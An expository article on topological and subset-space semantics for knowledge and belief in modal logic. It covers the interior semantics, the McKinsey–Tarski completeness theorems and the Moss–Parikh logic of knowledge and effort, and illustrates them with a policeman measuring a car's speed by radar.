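# Subset-space and topological semantics for knowledge and belief

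## Possible worlds, observations and open sets

Subset-space semantics and topological semantics are mathematical models of what an agent knows, believes or could find out. They belong to epistemic logic, the part of modal logic that treats "the agent knows that" and "the agent believes that" as operators on sentences. Most work in epistemic logic starts from a set of possible situations and a record of which ones the agent cannot rule out. Subset-space models also include observations, representing each as the set of situations it leaves open. If these sets meet certain conditions, they form a topology, the structure mathematicians use to reason about nearness and approximation, and much existing mathematics can then be applied to questions about evidence.

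### Propositions and accessible worlds

A possible world is a complete way for things to be, or complete enough for the question at hand. If the question is only how fast a car is travelling, a world can be a speed. If X is the set of all worlds, a proposition is a subset of X, namely the set of worlds where it is true. For example, "the car is doing more than 50" is the set of all speeds above 50. Negation becomes complement, "and" becomes intersection, "or" becomes union, and one proposition entails another when the first set lies inside the second. This treatment is coarse because two sentences true at exactly the same worlds count as the same proposition, even if they look different to someone reasoning about them.

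In *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka added an agent to this framework. Each world x has a set R(x) of *accessible* worlds, the ones the agent cannot rule out if x is the actual world. The sentence Kφ, "the agent knows φ", is true at x when φ is true at every world in R(x). Its dual Lφ, short for ¬K¬φ and read "for all the agent knows, φ", is true at x when φ is true at some world in R(x). *Logic and Topology for Knowledge, Knowability, and Belief* (Bjorndahl and Özgün, 2016) explains the usual intuition that the accessible worlds are those compatible with the agent's evidence. In its example, a card player holding three aces knows that her opponent does not hold two, because no deal compatible with her own hand gives the opponent two.

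The properties of R determine how far the agent can reflect on her own knowledge. The table lists five common axioms, in which the star stands for K (knowledge) or B (belief).

| Axiom | Formula | In words | Condition on R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | ★φ → φ | What she knows is true | Reflexive: x is in R(x) |
| D | ★φ → ¬★¬φ | She never believes both φ and its negation | Serial: R(x) is never empty |
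| 4 | ★φ → ★★φ | If she knows φ, she knows that she does | Transitive: if y is in R(x), then R(y) lies inside R(x) |
| 5 | ¬★φ → ★¬★φ | If she does not know φ, she knows that she does not | Euclidean: if y is in R(x), then R(x) lies inside R(y) |
| .2 | ¬★¬★φ → ★¬★¬φ | If for all she knows she knows φ, then she knows that φ is possible | Directed: if y and z are in R(x), then R(y) and R(z) overlap |

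Each condition makes its formula true for every φ. For 4, suppose φ holds throughout R(x). For any y in R(x), R(y) lies inside R(x), so φ holds throughout R(y) and the agent knows φ at y. She therefore knows at x that she knows φ. The argument for .2, the least familiar of the five, is similar. Suppose φ holds throughout R(y) for some y in R(x). For any z in R(x), R(z) shares a world with R(y). Since φ is true at that world, φ is possible at z.

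All the standard systems also contain two background principles, distribution and necessitation. Distribution, ★(φ → ψ) → (★φ → ★ψ), lets the agent draw consequences, and necessitation means that she knows every theorem of the logic. Together they make her logically omniscient, meaning that she knows everything that follows from what she knows. Özgün (2017), in *Evidence in Epistemic Logic*, counts this among the features that make the standard notions of knowledge and belief too strong. Topological models of knowledge mostly do not solve this problem.

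S4 adds the axioms T and 4 to that background, S4.2 adds .2 to S4, and S5 adds 5 to S4. KD45 adds D, 4 and 5 to the background, without T. Each system is *sound and complete* for the relations that satisfy its conditions, which means that its axioms prove exactly the sentences true at every world of every model with such a relation. These relations are the preorders (reflexive and transitive relations) for S4, the directed preorders for S4.2, and the equivalence relations for S5. An equivalence relation divides X into separate cells, and R(x) is the cell that contains x.

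Logicians and philosophers have long disagreed about which system describes knowledge. According to Özgün's survey, Hintikka takes S4, Wolfgang Lenzen and Robert Stalnaker defend S4.2, computer scientists work with S5, and philosophers often reject S5 as too strong. The problem is axiom 5, which implies that someone who is confidently wrong about φ, and so does not know φ, knows that she does not know it. KD45 is much less contested as a logic of belief. Its axioms 4 and 5 together make R(y) equal to R(x) whenever y is in R(x), so the agent has the same beliefs at every world she considers possible. Because KD45 lacks T, the actual world x may lie outside R(x), in which case her beliefs can be false.

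### A car and a radar

Dabrowski, Moss and Parikh, in *Topological Reasoning and The Logic of Knowledge*, imagine a policeman measuring the speed of passing cars. He can learn more about the same cars by using a better instrument. Baltag, Bezhanishvili and Fernández-Duque, in *The Topology of Surprise*, use a version they credit to Parikh, Moss and Steinsvold, in which the speed limit is 50 miles per hour. This section uses the same limit.

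Each world is a possible speed of the car, and the set of worlds is the positive real numbers, X = (0, ∞). (A round bracket excludes the endpoint of an interval, and a square bracket includes it.) Let P = (50, ∞) be the proposition that the car is doing over 50, and let Q = (0, 50] be its negation, that the car is doing at most 50.

The car's true speed is 51 mph. A radar with an error of less than 5 mph shows 51, so the policeman's observation is the interval (46, 56). This interval contains speeds on both sides of 50, so he knows neither P nor Q, though he knows that the car is doing less than 60. A better radar, with an error of less than 0.5 mph, also shows 51 and gives him the interval (50.5, 51.5). Every speed in that interval is over 50, so the observation entails P and he now knows that the car is speeding.

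Observations in this example are always correct, meaning that the interval contains the true speed. The example excludes faulty radars, such as one that gives 40 to 45 for a car doing 51. Only certain theories of belief cover misleading evidence of this kind.

### Open sets and their relatives

A *topology* on X is a family of subsets of X, the *open* sets, such that the empty set and X itself are open, the intersection of any two open sets is open, and the union of any collection of open sets, finite or infinite, is open. One usually specifies a topology by giving a *basis*, a family of open sets such that every nonempty open set is a union of sets in the family. For speeds, the basis consists of the open intervals (a, b), which are the possible radar readings, and it generates the standard topology on the line.

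Under this interpretation, the conditions on open sets make sense. Intersecting two readings combines their information. For example, (50.5, 56) and (46, 51.5) combine into (50.5, 51.5), which entails that the speed is between 50 and 52, though neither reading entails this alone. A union of readings need not be a reading. No radar gives the reading "between 19 and 21 or between 79 and 81", but whenever this is true, some reading entails it. A proposition is open here if, wherever it is true, some available observation that is also true there entails it.

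The definition does not require infinite intersections of open sets to be open. For example, the intervals (49, 51), (49.5, 50.5), (49.75, 50.25) and so on are all open, but the only speed they all contain is 50. Every interval around 50 contains other speeds too, so the set {50} is not open, and no finite number of measurements can establish that a car is going exactly 50.

The remaining vocabulary describes how a set sits among the open sets.

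- A *neighbourhood* of x is an open set containing x. Both (46, 56) and (50.5, 51.5) are neighbourhoods of 51; only the first is a neighbourhood of 50.
- The *interior* of A, int(A), is the set of worlds that have a neighbourhood inside A. It is the largest open set inside A. The interior of [50, 60] is (50, 60), since any interval around 50 spills over below it and any interval around 60 spills over above.
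- A set is *closed* when its complement is open. [50, 60] is closed, because (0, 50) and (60, ∞) together make an open set. Closed is not the opposite of open: (50, 60] is neither, and X is both.
- The *closure* of A is the set of worlds whose every neighbourhood meets A, and it is the smallest closed set containing A. The closure of (50, 60) is [50, 60]. The closure of A is also the complement of the interior of A's complement, so either operation yields the other.
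- A set is *dense* when its closure is all of X, or, what comes to the same, when it meets every nonempty open set. The interval (46, 56) is not dense, because (60, 61) misses it. The two intervals (0, 50) and (50, ∞) together, all speeds except 50, form a dense open set: no reading, however fine, lies wholly outside it.

In these terms P is open, since even a car doing 50.001 has a fine enough reading that lies wholly above 50. Q is closed but not open, and it fails to be open only at 50. A car doing 49 has the neighbourhood (48, 50) inside Q, but every open interval around 50 includes higher speeds, so no reading can show that a car doing exactly 50 is within the limit. Georgatos (1993), in *Modal Logics of Topological Spaces*, makes the same observation about a limit of 80 kilometres per hour. If measurements are open intervals, the policeman never finds out whether a car doing exactly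 80 has broken the law. When Q is false, it can always be refuted, because any speed over 50 has a reading that lies wholly above 50.

The intervals need to be open. If radars reported closed intervals, [49, 50] and [50, 51] would both be possible observations of a car doing 50. Their intersection is {50}, so {50} would be an open set. The same would hold for every other speed, and therefore every set of speeds would be open. This is the *discrete* topology, which Baltag and colleagues give as the case of omniscience. At the other extreme they put the *trivial* topology, where only the empty set and X are open, as the case of complete ignorance. The standard topology on the line sits between the two, and choosing it assumes that a radar reading that is correct at one speed is also correct at slightly lower and slightly higher speeds.

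### What accessibility leaves out

For the coarse reading, R(51) in Hintikka's terms is the interval (46, 56), which fixes everything the policeman knows about the speed. Two policemen with this reading have the same accessible worlds and the same knowledge, even if one also has the finer radar, still unused, and the other has no further instrument. Only the first could find out that the car is speeding, and R does not represent this difference. R also does not represent whether the interval came from a single reading or from the overlap of (46, 58) and (44, 56).

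A family of sets supplies what is missing. For the first policeman, it contains all the open intervals; for the second, it needs to contain little more than X and (46, 56). Özgün's main reason for turning to topology is that the relational models of Hintikka's tradition cannot represent the grounds of knowledge. Bjorndahl and Özgün describe the contrast as one between evidence in hand, which determines what the agent knows now, and evidence "out there", which affects what she could come to know.

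The same contrast arises in computation. Dabrowski and colleagues also consider someone who runs a program that computes a function f. After ten steps, this person has learned that f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 2, so f may be the successor function, which adds one to its input. Ten more steps might show that f(2) = 7, which would rule this out. But no number of steps can establish that f is the successor function, even if it is. The claim is therefore like "the speed is exactly 50", which observation can refute if it is false but cannot prove if it is true. Here the worlds are the functions that f might be, and the observations are finite stretches of output.

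Accessibility relations can express at least some of this, but a single relation between bare worlds is not enough. Dabrowski and colleagues describe their models as relational ones in which each "world" is a pair of a point and a set containing it, with one relation for moving the point within the set and another for shrinking the set.

### Origins

The topological reading of modal logic is older than the relational one. In the 1930s logicians interpreted intuitionistic logic, which ties truth to proof, in topological spaces, treating open sets as stages of information about a point. In 1944 J. C. C. McKinsey and Alfred Tarski read the modal box as topological interior and proved that the resulting logic is S4, but their work did not concern knowledge. Relational models took over in the 1950s and 1960s. Van Benthem and Bezhanishvili, in *Modal Logics of Space*, suspect this was because they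 are simpler, since "true at all accessible worlds" uses one quantifier and "there is an open set around this world throughout which it is true" uses two. Epistemic logic then developed with relational models. In computer science, Steven Vickers developed topology as a logic of finite observation in 1989. Partly influenced by this work, Lawrence Moss and Rohit Parikh published their logic of knowledge and effort in 1992. It evaluates a sentence at a world together with an information state, and has one operator for knowledge and another for the effort that shrinks the state. They wanted a logic weak enough to capture only the easy parts of topological reasoning.

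## Knowledge as the interior of a proposition

The simplest definition of knowledge on a topological space uses the interior. Let x be the actual world and P a proposition. The agent knows P at x when some open set contains x and lies inside P, which means x is in the interior of P, written int(P). The open set stands for an observation that is true at x and entails P.

Logicians call the resulting account the *interior semantics*. A model assigns a set of worlds to each atomic sentence. Negation is still complement, and conjunction is still intersection. The formula ★φ, read "the agent knows φ", is true at the worlds in the interior of the set where φ is true. (We use ★, as in the table of axioms above, because K has a different meaning in the Moss–Parikh logic.) The dual ¬★¬φ is true at the worlds in the closure of that set, so it is true at x when every observation true at x is compatible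 with φ.

In the radar example, the policeman knows P (the car is doing over 50) when its speed is 51, because the interval (50.5, 51.5) lies within P. At 49 he knows the negation, Q, because (48, 50) lies within Q. At exactly 50 he knows neither, although Q is true.

### The laws of interior and the axioms of S4

The interior operator obeys four laws, the Kuratowski axioms, which Özgün matches one by one with the principles of S4.

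| Law for interior | Principle of S4 | Why the law holds |
|---|---|---|
| int(X) = X | Necessitation: from φ, infer ★φ | X is itself open |
| int(A) ⊆ A | T: ★φ → φ | The open set inside A contains x, so x is in A |
| int(A ∩ B) = int(A) ∩ int(B) | ★(φ ∧ ψ) ↔ (★φ ∧ ★ψ) | The intersection of two open sets is open |
| int(A) ⊆ int(int(A)) | 4: ★φ → ★★φ | An open set is a neighbourhood of every world in it |

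The conjunction principle in the third row replaces the distribution axiom, ★(φ → ψ) → (★φ → ★ψ). To derive distribution, suppose the agent knows both φ → ψ and φ. By the conjunction principle, she knows their conjunction. The conjunction entails ψ, so any open set inside it also lies inside ψ, and she therefore knows ψ.

This law depends on the agent being able to combine observations. Dabrowski and colleagues mention quantum mechanics as a setting where the possible observations would not be closed under intersection, so the law could fail there. Even on the line, the law covers only finite conjunctions. If a car's speed is exactly 51, a policeman knows that it is within 1/n of 51 for every positive integer n. He does not know the conjunction of these propositions, "the speed is exactly 51", because {51} contains no open interval. With an accessibility relation, by contrast, an agent who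 knows each of infinitely many propositions also knows their conjunction, because all of them are true throughout R(x).

The fourth law gives the policeman positive introspection without requiring him to reflect on his own state of mind. Suppose he knows P, that the car is over 50, from the observation (50.5, 51.5). At any other speed in the interval, such as 50.6, the same observation would still be true and entail P, so he would still know P. The interval therefore lies inside the set of worlds where he knows P, which is all that ★★P requires.

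### What observation can verify or refute

At speed 50, Q is true but no observation establishes it. *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* (Genin and Kelly 2017) gives a general account of such cases. It defines a *method* as a rule that takes each possible observation to a conclusion. A method is infallible if its conclusion is true whenever the observation is. A *verifier* for a proposition H is an infallible method that, given enough information, settles on a conclusion that entails H if and only if H is true. H is verifiable if it has a verifier, refutable if its complement has one, and decidable if both H and its complement have one.

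They then state that H is verifiable exactly when it is open. If H is open, a method can conclude H once the observation entails H and otherwise conclude nothing. This method never errs, and wherever H is true, some available observation leads it to conclude H. Conversely, suppose H has a verifier and is true at x. Some observation E that is true at x must lead the verifier to a conclusion that entails H. Since the verifier is infallible, its conclusion is true at every world in E, so E lies inside H. Every world in H therefore has a neighbourhood inside H, so H is open.

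The closed propositions are therefore the refutable ones. P is verifiable and Q is refutable, but neither is decidable. On the line, only the empty set and X are both open and closed, so no question with two possible answers is decidable. Other spaces have more decidable propositions. For example, suppose a world is an infinite sequence of zeros and ones, which the agent observes digit by digit. She can decide whether the third digit is zero, and she can verify that a zero occurs somewhere. She can refute that every digit is zero, but she cannot verify it.

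A less cautious policeman could presume that every car is within the limit until a reading shows otherwise. If the car is doing 50, he is right from the start and never changes his mind. If it is doing 50.001, he is wrong until his radar is precise enough. Genin and Kelly count this as verification *in the limit*. The method succeeds for many propositions that are not open, but only by risking error, and under the interior semantics its conclusions do not count as knowledge.

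These results assume that an observation rules worlds out for certain. Real instruments have random errors, and a random sample may rule out nothing. For example, a coin of any bias strictly between 0 and 1 can produce any finite run of heads and tails. Genin and Kelly therefore replace infallibility with a bound on the chance of error. A hypothesis H is statistically verifiable if, for every bound α above zero, there is a series of tests, one for each sample size, that meets two conditions. When H is false, each test has a chance of at most α of concluding H. When H is true, the chance of concluding H approaches 1 as the sample grows. Under weak conditions on the samples, they prove that the statistically verifiable hypotheses are again the open sets of a topology, and that this topology is unique. For the coin, the open intervals of biases form a basis for this topology. "The bias is exactly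 0.5" is then refutable but not verifiable, like "the speed is exactly 50".

### Why negative introspection fails

Under axiom 5, ¬★φ → ★¬★φ, an agent who does not know φ knows that she does not. Since P is open, the policeman knows P exactly where it is true, on (50, ∞), and does not know it on (0, 50]. The interior of (0, 50] is (0, 50), which excludes 50. At 50, he therefore does not know that the car is speeding and does not know that he does not know it, so the axiom fails there. Any open interval he observes around 50 contains speeds above 50, at which he would know P.

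Axiom 5 fails for the policeman at 50 because "I do not know that the car is speeding" is a refutable proposition that he cannot verify. The usual objection to the axiom involves someone who is confidently wrong, but the policeman has made no mistake and holds no false belief.

Axiom 5 holds throughout a space only if every open set is also closed. The weaker axiom .2 requires only that the closure of every open set be open. Spaces that meet this condition are called *extremally disconnected*, and Özgün reports a theorem by David Gabelaia that S4.2 is their logic. The real line is not extremally disconnected, since the closure of (50, ∞) is [50, ∞), which is not open.

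### The McKinsey–Tarski theorems

The four laws show that S4 is sound for topological models. McKinsey and Tarski proved in 1944 that it is also complete, meaning that any sentence true at every world of every topological model has a proof in S4.

A modern proof uses relational models. If S4 does not prove φ, then by relational completeness φ is false at some world in a model whose accessibility relation R is a preorder on a set X. Let the open sets be the *upward-closed* sets, which contain everything accessible from any of their members. Unions and intersections of upward-closed sets, even infinite ones, are upward-closed, so these sets form a topology. A space where all intersections of open sets are open is called an *Alexandrov space*. Each world x then has a smallest neighbourhood, the set R(x) of worlds accessible from x. Some open set around x lies inside A exactly when R(x) does,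 so "true throughout some neighbourhood of x" is equivalent to "true at every world accessible from x". By induction on the length of sentences, the two semantics agree on every sentence at every world, so φ is false in a topological model too.

Conversely, every Alexandrov space determines a preorder in which y is accessible from x when every open set containing x also contains y. The upward-closed sets of this preorder are the original open sets, so relational models of S4 amount to a special class of topological models. Every finite space is Alexandrov, but the real line is not, because the open intervals around 50 intersect in {50}, which is not open.

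The second theorem is that S4 is also the logic of the real line alone, so any sentence that S4 does not prove is false somewhere on the line for a suitable choice of propositions. This is harder to prove than the first theorem and more surprising, because one might expect a single, highly regular space to obey further laws.

A counterexample on a preorder can be carried over to the line. Suppose there are three worlds a, b and c, where each world is accessible from itself and b and c are also accessible from a. If P is true only at b, the agent can reach b from a, where she knows P, and also c, where she knows that P is false, so axiom .2 fails at a. We can map speeds to these worlds by sending 50 to a, all higher speeds to b and all lower speeds to c. This map is *continuous*, because the speeds sent into any open set form an open set, and *open*, because it takes open sets to open sets.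 Van Benthem and Sarenac note in *The Geometry of Knowledge* that continuous open maps preserve the truth of modal sentences, so axiom .2 also fails at 50.

The proof requires a map of this kind for every finite preorder in which some world has access to all the others. Aiello, van Benthem and Bezhanishvili (2001), in *Reasoning About Space*, build the map from infinite paths through the preorder. At each step a path either stays where it is or moves to another accessible world, so a path corresponds to an infinite sequence of zeros and ones. The set of all such sequences, with finite initial segments as observations, is the *Cantor space*, so the construction proves completeness for that space. For the line, they remove paths until each number between 0 and 1 corresponds to exactly one, through its binary expansion. They then send each remaining path to a world determined by where it ends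 up. The interval (0, 1) has the same topology as the whole line, so the counterexample carries over to the line.

The theorem covers every space whose topology comes from a distance and which has no isolated points, meaning that no single world is an open set. Speeds and planes both qualify. The condition on isolated points matters because it excludes the discrete topology, in which the agent is omniscient. McKinsey and Tarski also assumed that the space is separable, meaning that it has a countable dense subset. According to *The Baire closure and its logic* (2021), Rasiowa and Sikorski later removed this assumption with an elaborate use of the axiom of choice. *A New Proof of the McKinsey-Tarski Theorem*, by Bezhanishvili, Bezhanishvili and colleagues, gives a proof that relies less on the distance and more on the topology.

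The theorem also shows how little this language can express. The line and the Cantor space have the same logic, even though no question is decidable on the line and many are in the Cantor space. The line is *connected*, meaning that it is not the union of two disjoint nonempty open sets. As Aiello and colleagues explain, the language needs a further operator, "true at every world", to express connectedness.

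### Known or only knowable

The definition requires only that a suitable open set exist, not that the agent have observed it. If the car is doing 51 and the policeman has only the coarse reading (46, 56), he still knows P under the interior semantics, because (50.5, 51.5) is an open set that contains 51 and lies within P. For the same reason, he would know P even before switching the radar on.

This holds however one sets up the example. Aiello and colleagues point out that the truth of a sentence at x depends only on what happens inside a neighbourhood of x, however small. If the policeman rules out every speed outside (46, 56) and we delete those speeds, every sentence keeps its truth value at 51, so an observation makes no difference to what the agent "knows" in this sense.

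Bjorndahl and Özgün take the interior to represent what the agent *could* come to know, and they add a separate operator for what she knows now. Dabrowski and colleagues get a similar result by translating the box of S4 as "after some effort, the agent knows". One could also read the open sets as evidence the agent already has, and van Benthem and Sarenac suggest thinking of the topology as a collection of theories or databases at the agent's disposal. That reading works for some cases but fits the radar example badly, because the policeman would already need to have both (50.5, 51.5) and (48.5, 49.5), which contradict each other, and he couldn't tell which was correct.

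The objection seems right, and "knowable" is the better word for truth in the interior sense. The axioms remain plausible under that reading. If an observation can establish P, it can also establish that P is knowable. At speed 50, P is not knowable, and no observation can establish that it is unknowable. But axiom 4 can hold for what is knowable even if people sometimes know something without knowing that they know it.

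### A fixed margin for error

The philosopher Timothy Williamson rejects axiom 4 for knowledge. In one of his examples, someone looks at a crowd and does not know exactly how many people are in it. On his view, her knowledge needs a *margin for error*, meaning that she knows P in one situation only if P is also true in the situations she cannot reliably tell apart from it.

If the margin is 0.6 mph, then at true speed x the policeman cannot rule out any speed in (x − 0.6, x + 0.6), and he knows what is true throughout that interval. At 51 the interval is (50.4, 51.6). Every speed in it is over 50, so he knows P. But it includes 50.5, where his interval would be (49.9, 51.1) and he would not know P. So at 51 he knows that the car is speeding but does not know that he knows it.

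Each further level of knowledge requires a value 0.6 higher. He knows P from 50.6 upwards, knows that he knows it from 51.2, and reaches the third level at 51.8. Assuming axiom 4 would lead to a contradiction. Since he knows P at 51, he would know that he knows it, so he would have to know P at 50.5 as well. By the same reasoning, he would have to know P at 50, where it is false.

The effect disappears if one quantifies over all margins, as the interior does. With a margin of m, he knows P from 50 + m upwards. For every speed above 50 some m is small enough, so P is knowable on all of (50, ∞), which is P itself. Repeating the operation gives the same set. At 51, a margin of 0.6 leaves the interval (50.4, 51.6). That margin is too coarse at 50.5, but P is still knowable there because a margin of 0.4 is fine enough.

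This does not refute Williamson. His argument concerns a person with limited powers of discrimination, while the interior allows the instrument to improve without limit and to be better at some speeds than at others. No single instrument has this property. A radar with a fixed margin gives n levels of knowledge at 51 only if the margin is no larger than 1/n, so a good enough radar can provide any finite number of levels, but no radar with a fixed margin provides them all.

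Whether the argument applies to the policeman's actual knowledge depends on whether he knows what his evidence is. In the calculation above, the interval moves with the true speed, and he cannot tell exactly which interval he has. This is a reasonable description of judging a car's speed by eye. *Uncertainty About Evidence* (2019) treats a similar case of Williamson's, in which someone looks at the minute hand of a clock. In one of its models, a world includes both the position of the hand and the precision of the observation, so the viewer can be unsure about either.

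If the radar instead has a display that shows "51, error less than 0.6", the policeman can read off the interval (50.4, 51.6), and he would read the same interval at every speed in it. He knows P at all of those speeds, so he also knows that he knows it. Bjorndahl and Özgün make this assumption explicitly, calling evidence in hand "transparent" when the agent cannot be mistaken about what it is or what it entails. The Moss–Parikh logic also evaluates knowledge by holding the interval fixed while the speed varies within it.

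## Truth at a world and an information state

If a car is doing 51 and the policeman's only reading is (46, 56), he knows that the car is speeding according to the interior semantics. He does not know this according to Moss and Parikh's semantics, which evaluates every sentence at a pair consisting of the actual world and the agent's current information state. At 51, "He knows that the car is speeding" can therefore be false with this reading but true with a more precise one.

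### The truth clauses

A *subset frame* is a pair (X, O), where X is a set of worlds and O is a family of nonempty subsets of X, the possible information states. X itself belongs to O and represents having observed nothing. Dabrowski and colleagues call the members of O "opens" even when these sets do not form a topology, but suggest "results" or "evidence" for uses further from topology. A *valuation* assigns to each atomic sentence the set of worlds where it is true. A *model* is a frame with a valuation.

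Sentences of the language are built from atomic sentences using ¬, ∧, K and □, which can be nested in any order. They are true or false at *epistemic scenarios*, which are pairs (x, U) where U is an information state and x is a world in U.

| Sentence | True at (x, U) when |
|---|---|
| A (atomic) | x is in the set that the valuation assigns to A |
| ¬φ | φ is not true at (x, U) |
| φ ∧ ψ | φ and ψ are both true at (x, U) |
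| Kφ | φ is true at (y, U) for every y in U |
| Lφ | φ is true at (y, U) for some y in U |
| □φ | φ is true at (x, V) for every V in O with x ∈ V ⊆ U |
| ◇φ | φ is true at (x, V) for some V in O with x ∈ V ⊆ U |

Kφ is true at a world x and an information state U when φ is true at every world in U, with U held fixed. Kφ therefore has the same truth value at every world in U. □φ is true at x and U when φ is true at x and V for every information state V that contains x and lies inside U. U is itself one such V, so □φ entails φ. New information is always correct because V must contain x, and gaining it never changes the world because x stays fixed.

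*Topological Subset Space Models for Public Announcements* (2013) illustrates the pairs with a probe that lands at an unknown point x. If the probe returns measurements, the scenario is (x, U), where U contains the points compatible with them. If it returns none, the scenario is (x, X).

Başkent (2007) points out in *Topics in Subset Space Logic* that neither operator leads outside U. At (51, (50.5, 51.5)), no sentence can express that a coarser reading would have left the policeman unsure. Expressing this requires a further operator, such as the "overlap" operator that Başkent credits to Heinemann, which ranges over all the information states containing x, including those not inside U.

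### The policeman's readings

Let the worlds be the speeds in (0, ∞), let the information states be the nonempty open sets of speeds, and let P again be "the car is doing over 50". Suppose the reading is (46, 56). The table gives the truth values for three possible speeds.

| Sentence | In words | 49 | 50 | 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | The car is speeding | false | false | true |
| KP | He knows that it is | false | false | false |
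| LP | For all he knows, it is | true | true | true |
| ◇KP | Some further effort would let him know that it is | false | false | true |
| ◇K¬P | Some further effort would let him know that it is not | true | false | false |
| □LP | No further effort would rule out that it is | false | true | true |

At 51, shrinking (46, 56) to (50.5, 51.5) makes KP true, so ◇KP is true in (46, 56). At 49, shrinking (46, 56) to (48, 50) removes every speed above 50, so □LP is false. At 50, the car is not speeding, but every open set around 50 contains higher speeds, so LP remains true whatever he observes. L¬P also remains true, because 50 itself is never ruled out. Therefore □(LP ∧ L¬P) is true at 50, and he can never find out whether the car is speeding. Georgatos (2000), in *Knowledge Theoretic Properties of Topological Spaces*, uses a sentence of this form to say that a point is on the *boundary* of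 a set, meaning that it is in both the closure of the set and the closure of its complement.

The order of the operators matters. At 51, ◇KP is true but K◇KP is false. The policeman could find out that the car is speeding, but he does not know that he could, because he cannot rule out 49, where no effort would show that it is speeding. He does know P → ◇KP, because it is true at every speed in his interval. But he does not know ◇(KP ∨ K¬P), that he can find out whether the car is speeding, because the speed might be exactly 50.

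### An interval and the irrational numbers

Dabrowski and colleagues use a similar example on the real numbers, with the nonempty open sets as information states. The atomic sentence S is true on the interval [0, 2]. Suppose the actual number is 1 and the information state is (0, 3). Then S is true, but the agent does not know it, because (0, 3) also contains 2.5, where S is false. If she shrinks her state to (0.5, 1.1), she knows S, so ◇KS is true at (1, (0, 3)).

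They add that this shrinking is possible at every point of the interval, but it is impossible at the endpoints. S is true at 2, but no observation can establish it there because every open set around 2 contains larger numbers. Replacing [0, 2] with (0, 2) would make their claim correct.

Every nonempty open set contains both rational and irrational numbers, so K□LI and K□L¬I are both true at (1, ℝ), where I is the proposition that the number is irrational and ℝ is the whole line. The agent therefore knows in advance that no measurement will show whether the number is rational. Measurement can at least refute "the speed is exactly 50" when it is false, but it can neither prove nor refute "the speed is irrational".

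### Topological properties as valid sentences

A sentence is *valid in a model* if it is true at every scenario of the model. When the information states are the nonempty open sets of a topology, the validity of certain sentences about A corresponds to topological properties of the set where A is true.

| The set is | When this is valid | Example with speeds |
|---|---|---|
| Open | A → ◇KA | Over 50 |
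| Closed | □LA → A | At most 50 |
| Dense | □LA | Irrational |
| Nowhere dense | L◇K¬A | Exactly 50 |

The formula in the first row, A → ◇KA, means that whenever A is true, some effort would let the agent know it. To prove that the formula is valid exactly when A is open, first suppose that A is open and true at x, and that the agent is in state U. The intersection of U and A is open and contains x, so she can shrink her state to it and then know A. Conversely, suppose the formula is valid and A is true at x. Since the formula holds at the scenario (x, X), some open set V contains x and lies inside A. This is true for every x in A, so A is open. The first half of the proof relies on the intersection of two open sets being open, and it can fail in subset frames without this property.

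The sentence for closed sets is equivalent to ¬A → ◇K¬A, which expresses that the complement of A is open, so whenever A is false, some effort would refute it. For density, □LA requires every nonempty open set to contain a world where A is true. Dabrowski and colleagues use the shorter LA, which gives the same result because a valid sentence must hold at every information state.

Georgatos shows how to reason with these sentences by proving that the rational numbers are not closed. The rational numbers are dense, so □L¬I is valid. If they were also closed, □L¬I → ¬I would be valid, and ¬I would follow. Every real number would then be rational, which is false.

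A set is *nowhere dense* if every nonempty open set contains a nonempty open set disjoint from it. Georgatos expresses this with the sentence L◇K¬A, which says that in any state U, some world in U has a neighbourhood inside U where A is false throughout. So whatever the agent has observed, for all she knows some further observation would refute A. Dabrowski and colleagues give ◇L¬A, which Başkent repeats, but this is too weak because it only requires that no nonempty open set lie inside A. The irrational numbers meet this condition even though they are dense.

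In a topological model, ◇K corresponds to the operator ★ from the interior semantics, since ◇KA is true exactly when the actual world is in the interior of A. K on its own can make distinctions that the interior language cannot. Başkent compares two models on the real line, one where A is true nowhere and one where it is true only at π. The truth of a sentence of the interior language depends only on what is true near the point where it is evaluated, so at 0 it has the same truth value in both models. But at (0, ℝ), LA is false in the first model and true in the second.

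Sentences still cannot define some topological properties. Başkent gives two examples, connectedness and *compactness*, which means that whenever open sets cover the space, finitely many of them already do. No sentence is valid, under all valuations, on exactly the connected spaces. For example, the open set (0, 1) ∪ (2, 3) is disconnected as a subspace of the real line. All its scenarios are also scenarios of the line, which is connected, so any sentence valid on the line is valid on this set too. The same argument works for compactness, using the compact space [0, 1] and its open subset (0, 1), which is not compact.

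The obstacle is that validity covers every information state. At (x, X) alone, K means "true at every world", and the following sentence is true there for every choice of A exactly when X is connected:

K(A → ◇KA) ∧ K(¬A → ◇K¬A) → (KA ∨ K¬A)

It says that if the agent knows that she could settle whether A is true, she already knows the answer.

### When more information makes a sentence false

An atomic sentence keeps its truth value when the information state shrinks, because its truth depends only on the world. Sentences with this property are called *bi-persistent*, and they matter for the logic of topological spaces. A sentence φ is *persistent* if φ → □φ is valid in every model, so that once φ is true, it stays true as the state shrinks. KP is persistent, since P being true throughout U makes it true throughout every subset of U. But KP is not bi-persistent, because it can go from false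 to true. LP is not persistent, because an observation can rule P out.

Dabrowski and colleagues apply a similar idea to knowledge. They call φ *reliable* in a model if Kφ → □Kφ is valid there, so an agent who knows φ still knows it after gaining any further information. If this holds in every model, φ is *reliably known*. Every persistent sentence is reliably known. Suppose φ is true throughout U and the state shrinks to V. Each world y in V is also in U, so φ is true at (y, U) and, by persistence, at (y, V).

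Not all knowledge is reliable in this sense. One example is knowledge of ¬KP, "the policeman does not know that the car is speeding". KP is false at (51, (46, 56)) and would be false at every other speed in the interval, so he knows that he does not know P, and K¬KP is true. If he then gets the reading (50.5, 51.5), KP becomes true and K¬KP becomes false, so he loses a piece of knowledge by learning something. He was not mistaken earlier, because ¬KP was true then. The new reading changed its truth value because the sentence is about his information as well as the car.

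Georgatos sums up the idea behind the framework as "a restriction of our view increases our knowledge." This holds for sentences about the world, and more generally for persistent ones, but not for every sentence of the language, because some describe the agent's own ignorance.

The definition of an open sentence needs a similar adjustment. For any φ, Dabrowski and colleagues require φ → ◇K□φ to be valid, which means that if φ is true, the agent could, with some effort, come to know that φ will stay true. For atomic sentences, this is equivalent to A → ◇KA. The sentence ¬KP fails this requirement. If the car's speed is 51 and the policeman does not know that it is speeding, he could still learn this from a finer reading, so he can never know that his ignorance is permanent.

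### What counts as effort

Effort in this semantics is anything that moves the agent to a smaller information state containing the actual world. The policeman makes an effort by measuring again or using a better instrument. Georgatos gives the example of a claim that the ozone in the upper atmosphere has fallen by 12 per cent. Nobody can know this exactly, but more samples can narrow the interval around 12. Waiting can also count as effort. In an example Başkent quotes from Vickers, finding out whether a baby has green eyes might require a colour analyser, or just waiting if the baby is away at her grandparents'. Later authors also treat public announcements as a form of effort.

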